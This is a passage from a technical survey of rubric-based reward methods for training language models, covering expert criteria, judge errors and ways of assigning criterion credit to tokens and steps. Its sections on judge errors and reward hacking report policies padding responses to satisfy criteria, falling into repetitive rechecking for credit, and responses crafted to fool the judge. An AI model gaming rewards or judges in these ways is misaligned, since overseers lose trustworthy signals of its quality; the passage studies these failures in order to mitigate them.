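Nearly all the increase in usable groups came from grading the retrieval score, which does not involve the experts. Adding the rubric raised the share of usable groups by about three points, but only rewards that included it improved on the original question. This supports the researchers' view that a reward needs useful content as well as many possible values. The result was stable when a was lowered to 0.70 or 0.55, with Recall@3 changing by less than half a point.

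All eight rewrites failed in only 18% of groups, so most groups without a signal probably lacked one because all eight succeeded, not because the question was too hard. In those groups, a graded reward helps the policy choose among queries that already work.

The retrieval score counts a passage only if it contains a known answer string, although Bansal and colleagues describe their reward as needing no known answer for each question. The experiment therefore shows that a few expert judgments can improve a reward based on an answer key, but not that they can replace the answer key.

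### Scoring how a coding agent works

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for a coding agent's work process. The agent fixes reported software problems, and hidden tests determine whether the fix succeeds. Those tests can't distinguish an agent that reproduced the bug and checked its fix from one that ignored a failing check and passed by luck.

A judge reads the whole run and scores it from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. One concerns the fix itself, and the other six, which carry 85% of the weight, concern the agent's own checks, such as whether its tests reproduce the reported problem. The judge is told to penalise how an agent responds to an error, not the fact that an error message appeared, because errors are normal while an agent explores. The judge also sees the correct patch and the names of the official tests when they are available.

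On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the starting model solved 61.4%. Training on test results raised this to 69.1%, and training with the rubric raised it to 69.7%, a difference of about three problems. The test-based method already sampled up to 16 runs and chose eight with a mix of successes and failures, which avoided many groups that gave no training signal. This may have left little for a graded reward to add.

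The score that Peng and colleagues call a process reward assesses the process, but it averages the seven dimensions into one number for the whole run, so the policy gets no signal about which action was careless.

### Errors by the judge

A judge's mistakes, like a PRM's, do the most harm in training, where the policy can learn to exploit them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* by giving the judge less to decide. Working on questions about images, they split the criteria into two groups. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge assesses only the remaining criteria.

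The model that copies the value from the response does not receive the correct value, so it can't attribute that value to a response that never gave it. Neither model receives the image, because a model that had it might try to solve the problem itself.

After training, the model that carries out both tasks matched the reference labels on 95.0% of criteria, but it matched them on every criterion for only 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each. With 95.0% accuracy per criterion and independent errors, it would judge all ten criteria in a longer list correctly about 60% of the time. The reference labels were combined from several leading models, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

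Yu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 bad responses and measured how often they received credit they did not deserve.

| Type of response | With the program's check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

With the check, responses written to fool the judge gained undeserved credit less often, but still nearly a fifth of the time. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% with or without the check, so a normal accuracy test would not have shown the improvement.

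Policies trained with the full method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than policies trained on final answers alone. The training problems all had known answers, so the criteria supplemented an answer key. In open-ended tasks, fewer criteria may have a value that a program can check, so the judge would have to assess more of them.

Details that should not matter also affect judges' verdicts. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that verdicts depend on the wording and order of the criteria, and that some judges favour their own outputs. In one attack, small, natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered accuracy on a targeted topic by up to 27.9% without affecting benchmark results.

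### Missing and overlapping criteria

A judge may ignore any quality that the rubric leaves out. According to the survey, model-written criteria tend to focus on format and length and neglect feasibility and safety. On RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written criteria with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. On another test, GPT-4o was less accurate with carelessly generated criteria (42.9%) than with none (55.6%).

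This seems to conflict with the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that model-written criteria worked as well as physicians' criteria for training a policy. The reference answers are a likely explanation. A model can easily write a criterion for the recommended dose if the reference answer states it, but given only the question, it has to produce the right dose itself.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, add a separate overall score to cover what the criteria miss. GPT-5 writes weighted criteria from the prompt alone, and a smaller model judges each as met, partly met or not met. The same model also rates the whole response without seeing the criteria. The reward is

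$$R = \frac{s_{\text{rubric}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{overall}}}{1 + \alpha}$$

where both scores run from 0 to 1 and α is the weight of the overall score, which shrinks during training. If the prompt contains a requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit, the average includes a third score for it.

Four policies trained this way gained an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five tests of writing and instruction following. Those gains are relative to the starting policies, so they do not show how much the overall score contributed. The overall score also brings back the kind of judgment that the criteria were meant to make explicit, since nobody has specified what the judge should consider.

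When criteria overlap, a weighted sum counts the same quality more than once. The bicarbonate rubric has another important criterion, with a weight of 0.7, that requires the arithmetic behind 780 mEq and then the adjusted dose. If the judge gives credit for the arithmetic alone, response A rises from 0.43 to 0.54 and response B falls from 0.57 to 0.46, so the dangerous recommendation in response A gets the higher reward.

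Yu and colleagues prevent this by setting the reward to zero whenever a response fails an essential criterion. Response A would then get no credit for its arithmetic. But response B never applies the formula, which the rubric also marks as essential, so it would get zero too, and GRPO would treat the two the same. The rule protects against dangerous trade-offs but loses some of the finer distinctions that made the rubric useful. It also depends on the right criteria being marked as essential.

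Criteria can also be too easy. Once every response in a group meets all of them, the group gives no training signal, just as when every response passes under a pass-or-fail reward. The survey describes methods that add new criteria during training, based on differences between the current policy's responses and those of a reference policy.

For some tasks, comparing responses directly may work better than scoring them against any list of criteria. In a study of legal work covered by the survey, rankings from rubric scores correlated at only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while rankings from pairwise comparisons correlated at 0.91.

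### Reward hacking with rubrics

The formula limits one kind of reward hacking that affected PRMs. With positive weights, the reward can't exceed 1, so a policy can't keep raising it by adding filler steps. The policy can still gain reward by writing a long response that mentions everything a criterion might require, unless another criterion penalises irrelevant material.

Criteria for mistakes are meant to catch such behaviour, but they are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed theirs, the HealthBench score did not change. They suggest that a model writing criteria struggles to predict a policy's mistakes. The wording can also be wrong. They intended these criteria to describe good behaviour, so that meeting one earns credit, but the one for the bicarbonate prompt begins "Does not mention the risks". Under explicit aggregation, a judge that took it literally would reward a response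 for leaving the risks out.

DR Tulu, a research agent described in the survey, adds criteria against new forms of reward hacking as they appear during training. The hacks don't have to be predicted, but someone or something must notice them first. StitchCUDA combines the rubric with a reward for code that actually runs, so superficial compliance alone gets no reward. This works only when a program can test the result.

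Bansal and colleagues checked for reward hacking by using two judges that played no part in training to rate answers based on the retrieved passages. The average rating rose from 0.743 to 0.755 when the reward included the rubric. This is reassuring, but the judges could compare each answer with a known correct one. On an open-ended task with no such reference, they might miss the same errors as the training judge.

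### Who supplies the human judgment

Human judgment enters these methods mostly before training, through criteria, reference answers or tests.

| Work | Who wrote the criteria | Other source of correctness | Scope of each list |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | None | One conversation |
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o and o3-mini | Reference answers from people or stronger models | One prompt |
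| Bansal and colleagues | Researchers, from about 100 expert-graded pairs | Known answers | The whole task |
| Peng and colleagues | Researchers | Hidden tests and, where available, correct patches | The whole task |
| Yu and colleagues | Several leading models | Known answers | One prompt |
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-5 | None beyond the prompt | One prompt |

A criterion makes better use of an expert's time than a step label because it applies to every response the policy writes to a prompt, whereas a label in PRM800K applies to only one step of one solution. But new prompts usually need new criteria, which can take a long time to write. The survey reports that one set of long expert tasks took more than ten hours of expert time per task. General criteria like those of Bansal and colleagues avoid this work when every prompt poses the same kind of task. The generic list tested by Gunjal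 and colleagues worked less well on varied medical questions.

Model-written criteria avoid the cost of having people write them, but when there is no reference answer, they also remove the main human check on what the policy learns. The problem is worse when the same model writes the criteria and scores the answers. In a controlled comparison on ProfBench, a set of professional tasks covered by the survey, criteria written by the scoring model inflated the scores, while criteria written by human experts did not.

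## Dividing criterion verdicts among steps and tokens

A rubric gives a separate verdict on each criterion, but differences between responses can cancel out when the verdicts are added up. Suppose a medical rubric gives equal weight to stating the correct dose and warning about side effects. Response A gives the correct dose without a warning, while Response B gives the warning but a wrong dose. Both earn 0.5, so if they are the only two responses in the group, both advantages are zero. The policy learns nothing from them, even though the judge found one success and one failure in each.

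Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, avoid this by comparing the responses on each criterion before adding anything up. The credit that response i gets for criterion j is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j\,(z_{ij} - \bar{z}_j)}{\sum_{\ell} s_\ell}$$

where s_j is the criterion's weight, z_ij is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and z̄_j is the share of the group that meets it. The sum in the denominator covers the criteria with positive weights. Response A gets 1 × (1 − 0.5)/2 = +0.25 for the dose and −0.25 for the missing warning, and response B gets the reverse. A response's credits always add up to its ordinary advantage (without division by the standard deviation), so the formula only separates what the sum had merged.

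Such conflicts are common. Zhu and colleagues found that, during training, 54.6% of medical responses and 50.4% of science responses had at least one criterion credit with the opposite sign to the overall advantage. In those cases, the ordinary update encourages text that broke a criterion or discourages text that met one. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured the same problem in 1,000 mathematics solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a right answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with a wrong answer.

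### Crediting the tokens that a criterion affects

The signed credits show how much each criterion should count, but not which part of the response it concerns. To find the relevant part, CoCA runs the policy over the finished response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the criterion added as an instruction. It then compares the two sets of next-token probabilities at each token. Where they differ a lot, the choice of token probably matters for the criterion, and where they are nearly the same, the criterion has little bearing on that point in the text.

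The method measures this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, or about 0.69. Writing d_t for the divergence at token t, the token's weight and its credit for criterion j are

$$\omega_t = \frac{T\,e^{\beta d_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{\beta d_u}}, \qquad \text{credit}_t = A_{ij}\,\omega_t$$

where T is the number of tokens and β controls how concentrated the credit is. The weights average 1, so they move a criterion's credit around without changing its mean or its sign.

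Suppose response A has four tokens. The dose criterion shifts the predictions by 0.4 at the first token only, and the warning criterion shifts them by 0.4 at the last token only. With β = 5, the setting for medicine, each criterion gives its affected token a weight of 2.84 and the other three tokens 0.39 each. Adding up both criteria gives the four tokens advantages of about +0.61, 0, 0 and −0.61. The average advantage is still zero, but the policy now learns something from the response.

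Failures of omission are harder to assign to particular steps or tokens. Response A never mentions side effects, so no particular part of its text contains the failure. The predictions may shift most where a warning would naturally have started, and the negative credit then makes whatever A wrote there less likely. To learn to write a warning instead, the policy needs responses in the group that include one.

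Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on the medical and science prompts released by Gunjal and colleagues, with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. To save computation, CoCA redistributes only the two largest criterion credits in each response and spreads the rest evenly. With this shortcut, each training step took only 3.8% longer. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks and separate scores for two of them. MedQA consists of medical exam questions with fixed answers.

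| Training | Seven benchmarks | HealthBench | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 41.9% | 72.0% |
| Summed criteria | 60.3% | 47.5% | 73.8% |
| Imitating a copy that sees the rubric | 50.4% | 30.6% | 69.0% |
| Summed criteria and imitation | 56.7% | 42.1% | 72.1% |
| CoCA | 64.5% | 54.3% | 77.6% |
| CoCA with one set of token weights for all criteria | 61.7% | 50.1% | 73.9% |
| CoCA with its token weights shuffled | 53.1% | 39.4% | 69.2% |

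CoCA beat ordinary rubric training by 4.2 points on average. The same judge scored responses in training and testing, which could have inflated the result, but the lead was still 3.4 points when a different judge rescored the responses. A lenient judge also wouldn't easily explain the gain on MedQA. The lead fell to 1.3 points when the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

Longer responses might explain part of CoCA's gain in medicine. During medical training, its responses became much longer than those from ordinary rubric training, and a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. In science, CoCA's responses were shorter than those from ordinary rubric training in the second half of training, and its average gain was about 2.5 points, roughly half the gain in medicine.

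The shuffled version is the best evidence that it matters where credit is assigned. It kept the same token advantages but assigned them to random positions, and the trained policy was worse than the untrained model. Using the same token weights for every criterion kept only a third of CoCA's gain, so much of the benefit came from weighting tokens separately for each criterion.

### Why imitating a rubric-informed model can fail

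A rubric can also guide individual tokens through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher is given the rubric. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) proposes a version in which the model first learns to write a rubric for each question, so the teacher's prompt doesn't need a reference answer.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a similar method lowered the average score from 55.3% to 50.4%. Adding it to ordinary rubric training lowered the score from 60.3% to 56.7%. Their teacher was the policy itself, prompted with the dataset's existing rubric, so these results do not directly test the learned rubrics in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*.

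They argue that this happens because the imitation signal doesn't depend on which criteria the response met. They use an example with three possible next tokens to prove that a small step towards a better teacher can make the policy worse. The last column shows one such step, which multiplies each of the policy's probabilities by (teacher/policy)^0.1 and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Next token | Reward | Policy | Teacher | Policy after a small step |
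|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.064 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.549 |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.257 |

The teacher gives the middling token little probability, so the training step makes that token less likely. Most of the lost probability goes to the worst token, which was already common and is also likely under the teacher. The expected reward falls even though the policy has moved closer to a better teacher.

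Copying the teacher completely would raise the expected reward to 0.325, so the example doesn't show that imitation must eventually fail. But in this kind of training, the teacher is a copy of the policy and changes with it, so the policy may never match the teacher. Zhu and colleagues present the proof only as a plausible explanation for their results. They also found that the imitation signal opposed the signal from the judge's verdicts for about 49% of the criterion-token pairs they examined, close to the 50% expected by chance.

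CoCA also compares predictions with and without the criterion, but uses only the size of the overall difference. The judge's verdict determines whether to encourage or discourage the token. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the size of the difference with the signed change in the written token's probability, the average score fell to 54.2%.

### Step credit for agents

For an agent, the judge can list the steps behind each verdict. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which an agent writes code to carry out a user's request. Training relied entirely on a rubric and a judge, GPT-5.4, and the researchers used AppWorld's unit tests, which check the result, only for evaluation.

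For each request, the policy makes six attempts. The judge writes criteria from the request, adds more after reading each attempt, and merges them into one list. One request was to accept all pending payment requests from coworkers and friends, and its criteria included whether the agent had used the contact list to decide who was eligible. The judge marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable and cites the steps that justify the verdict. The method drops any criterion that no attempt failed, since such a criterion cannot distinguish the attempts.

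An attempt with p passes and f failures gets a reward of (p − f)/(p + f), which GRPO turns into an advantage A. The quality Q_j of step j is the share of the criteria citing it that passed, and a step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The advantage for each token in step j is then

$$a_j = A\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ 1 - Q_j & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

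where n_j is the number of tokens in the step and N is the total over all steps.

For example, suppose an attempt has an advantage of 1 and three steps of 10, 20 and 10 tokens, with pass shares of 1, 0.5 and 0. The weights add up to 1.5 and N is 40, so the step advantages are 40 × 1/(10 × 1.5) = 2.67, 40 × 0.5/(20 × 1.5) = 0.67, and 0. Multiplied by their step lengths, these add up to 40, the same total as an advantage of 1 on every token. If the attempt's advantage were −1, the three steps would get 0, −0.67 and −2.67.

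A step's total therefore depends only on its quality, so a longer step gains no extra influence. But no step can have the opposite sign from the whole attempt. A faulty step in a good attempt gets zero instead of a penalty, and a sound step in a bad attempt never gets a positive advantage. By contrast, CoCA can give opposite signs to different parts of one response, as a PRM can to different steps.

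The table shows success rates for Qwen3.6-27B. The harder AppWorld tasks involve apps that did not appear in training. The banking tasks come from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation that the policy was not trained on.

| Training signal | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Unit tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
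| Fixed rubric and step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Changing rubrics | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| Changing rubrics and step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| DRACO with the policy as its own judge | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% |

DRACO improved on the untrained model by 15.9 points on the normal tasks, but step credit accounts for only a small part of this gain. With changing rubrics, step credit raised success from 82.1% to 85.3%, or about five more of the 168 tasks. With a fixed rubric it added 0.8 points, and on the harder tasks it lowered success by 1.1 points. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so the smallest of these differences may be chance. Training with random rewards reached 74.0% on the normal tasks, which suggests that some of the overall gain did not come from the content of the rubrics.

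The fixed rubric limited the effect of step credit. It had 21 general criteria, and the policy was passing about 95% of them after 25 updates. When every criterion in an attempt gets the same verdict, all the steps have equal weight and the judge's citations make no difference. By the last quarter of training, this was true of 92% of attempts with the fixed rubric and 57% with the changing rubrics. Most of the changing criteria applied to only one request, so attempts kept failing some of them.

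This explains why step credit helped less with a fixed rubric, but not why it lowered success on the harder tasks. One possible cause is how the method handles step length. Gandhi and colleagues describe the update after unanimous verdicts as identical to ordinary GRPO, but the formula still gives each step an equal total. In the three-step example, unanimous passes would give token advantages of 1.33, 0.67 and 1.33 instead of 1 throughout. The fixed-rubric runs would then have favoured tokens in short steps for most of their training, whatever their quality.

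Judging with the policy itself instead of GPT-5.4 cut the cost from $1,607 to $316, but success on the normal tasks fell from 85.3% to 81.1%. That is only about a point above training on unit tests, so most of DRACO's lead over unit tests depended on a stronger judge. To see where the weaker judge went wrong, Gandhi and colleagues had the policy repeat GPT-5.4's judgments from an earlier run. It agreed on 89.4% of about 60,000 verdicts but passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed. It was worse at assembling the list of criteria, keeping 15 per request where GPT-5.4 kept 6. Many of the extra criteria gave no training signal because every attempt passed them.

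### Other ways of placing credit

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to predict how relevant each token is to a criterion. A strong language model supplies the training labels by marking the relevant text in responses, some of which deliberately break the criterion. During policy training, each token's reward for a criterion is its predicted relevance, positive if the response meets the criterion and negative if not. The method standardises these rewards within the response, averages them over the criteria and adds the result, at half weight, to the ordinary advantage.

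The standardisation can exaggerate weak predictions. If a response meets a criterion and its four tokens have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, they get advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give exactly the same advantages, although they barely differ. *Rubrics to Tokens* reports better results than all its baselines on instruction-following tests. Many instructions suit the method well because they concern specific tokens. For example, a ban on formulas concerns the tokens of any formula in the response.

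Xie and colleagues work on mathematics problems and have a judge assign each criterion to one numbered step. GPT-5 wrote the criteria by comparing its own correct and incorrect solutions to each problem. Some criteria reward sound reasoning or useful extras such as cross-checks, and others penalise known mistakes. The method standardises each step's rubric score against the scores of the same-numbered step in other solutions, then adds the result to the advantage from answer matching.

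On six mathematics benchmarks, this beat summed rubric rewards by 3.57 points for an 8-billion-parameter policy and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. It also seems to have improved the reasoning itself. On AIME 2025, the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. With summed rewards, 48.1% of solutions fell into repeated rewriting and rechecking, which earned rubric credit, and step-level rewards reduced this to 26.5%. But comparing steps by number is crude, because the third step may set up an equation in one solution and solve it in another. A difference in their scores may then be weak evidence of which was done better.

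*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's gradients to divide a criterion's reward among the tokens of a response. For each token, it calculates the gradient of the probability that the judge assigned to its own verdict, which measures how sensitive that probability is to the token. It then multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The product estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict and determines its share of the reward. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, so the verdicts don't come from a stronger model.

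Across three small policies, the method scored 2.0 to 3.5 points higher than summed criteria on average over four medical and science benchmarks. Only criteria that the judge marks as met produce token rewards. If a response lacks a required warning, its total is lower, but the method doesn't record where the failure occurred. Each token's return also includes the rewards of all later tokens, so early tokens tend to have larger returns than late ones even when the response is equally good throughout. This should average out over many samples, but it adds noise to each update.

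In *Using Experience Twice*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have an agent's policy write its own rubrics. After eight attempts at a task, the policy reads all of them without being told which succeeded and writes four candidate rubrics. A frozen model scores every attempt against each candidate, and the method keeps the rubric whose scores best match the attempts' ranking by actual reward. The method then measures how much the rubric changes the log-probability of each token the agent wrote, and adds 0.01 times this change to the token's ordinary advantage.

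This method, Online Rubric Self-Distillation, raised success on WebShop from 55.4% to 63.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and from 66.2% to 77.1% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Choosing among the four rubrics at random gave the larger policy only 69.9%, so checking them against actual results accounted for much of the gain. The check can't help when all eight attempts get the same reward, because there is no ranking to match.

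The results seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that imitating a rubric-informed copy did harm. One difference is the size of the correction. If the rubric doubles a token's probability, the token's advantage rises by only 0.007, but GRPO's own advantages are often around 1. Wu and colleagues also selected each rubric by its agreement with actual task success, while the medical and science tasks had no such check.

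| Method | Where it places credit | How it finds the place | Check on the outcome during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA | Tokens | Shift in the policy's predictions when it sees the criterion | None |
| DRACO | Agent turns | Steps cited by the judge | None |
| Rubrics to Tokens | Tokens | A separately trained model | Rules for requirements such as length, a judge for the rest |
| Step-wise Rubric Rewards | Solution steps | Step chosen by the judge | Answer matching |
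| Grad2Reward | Tokens | Gradients of the judge's verdict | None on open-ended tasks |
| Online Rubric Self-Distillation | Tokens | Change in each token's probability when the policy sees the rubric | Task reward from the environment |

The CoCA row lists no outcome check, but training still depended indirectly on known answers because the criteria from Gunjal and colleagues drew on reference answers. DRACO used no reference answers but relied on a judge stronger than the policy.

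### How close this comes to a process reward model

These methods show which parts of a response affected the verdicts on a list of criteria, but they can't make up for criteria missing from the list. If a medical response contains a false claim that no criterion covers, CoCA has no verdict to penalise it with. DRACO would give an uncited faulty step the average quality of the other steps. A PRM instead scores every step, including steps with errors that nobody thought to list.

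Unlike a PRM, the criterion methods need a finished response before the judge can reach its verdicts, and most also compare that response with others in its group. They therefore can't guide step-by-step search, though they can replace a PRM as a source of training signals.

A verdict can be assigned to exact tokens only when the output already consists of separately scored parts. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards the tokens of each criterion according to how well that criterion separates good responses from bad ones and whether it duplicates another. The model writes the criteria as a structured list, so a program can find where each one starts and ends. An essay has no such divisions, and its opening claim and final paragraph may together determine whether it meets a criterion for consistency.

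Zhu and colleagues made the most direct check of which words receive the credit. For 1,000 pairs of criteria and responses, they had GPT-6 Astra mark the words relevant to each criterion, then reviewed 200 of the pairs by hand. In 98.8% of the pairs, the average shift in predictions was larger on the marked words than on the rest. But the difference was often modest. In medicine, the average shift on the marked words was at least twice that on the rest in only 47% of pairs. If relevant words made up a tenth of a response and each got twice the credit of other words, they would receive only 18% of the total.

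The check also supports their theoretical guarantee less than it appears to. They prove that CoCA puts less credit on irrelevant tokens than even spreading would, provided that

$$\beta < \frac{8\Delta}{b^2}$$

where Δ is the difference between the average shifts on relevant and irrelevant tokens, and b is the range from the smallest shift to the largest. The check shows that Δ is usually positive, but it also has to be large enough. With β = 5 and shifts ranging over 0.4, it would have to exceed 0.10. The method may still work when this condition fails, but the proof would no longer apply.

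This check used a model's labels with some human review, so it is weaker than a test against expert labels like those in ProcessBench. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better task performance does not show that DRACO credits the right steps, and Wu and colleagues say that choosing rubrics by their agreement with outcomes doesn't fully determine which decisions deserve credit.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to comparing this kind of credit with PRMs. They adapted *Grad2Reward* to mathematics and compared the resulting policy with policies trained using three PRM methods. It averaged 43.5% over six test sets, compared with 42.2% for PURE, the minimum-score method described earlier, and about 37% for the other two. The lead over PURE is small, and on AIME 2025 it is one question out of 30. They did not test a policy trained on answer matching alone, so the comparison does not show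 how much of the performance came from token-level credit.

A more informative comparison could use existing human step labels. Researchers could treat the step with the lowest criterion credit as the predicted error, then compare these predictions with a PRM's on ProcessBench for mathematics and AgentProcessBench for agents. Both methods would need the same access to reference answers, since criteria written from an answer key could reveal the mistake.

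Open-ended tasks would need new labels. For each criterion, experts could mark the sentences that met or broke it, and record omissions separately because they have no sentence to mark. Researchers could then train copies of one policy on summed criteria, on localised criteria, and on a PRM whose step labels came from the same judge. Each method should use the same amount of judging, and people not involved in training should assess the results. Including a version with shuffled credit, as Zhu and colleagues did, would show whether any advantage came from where the credit was placed.
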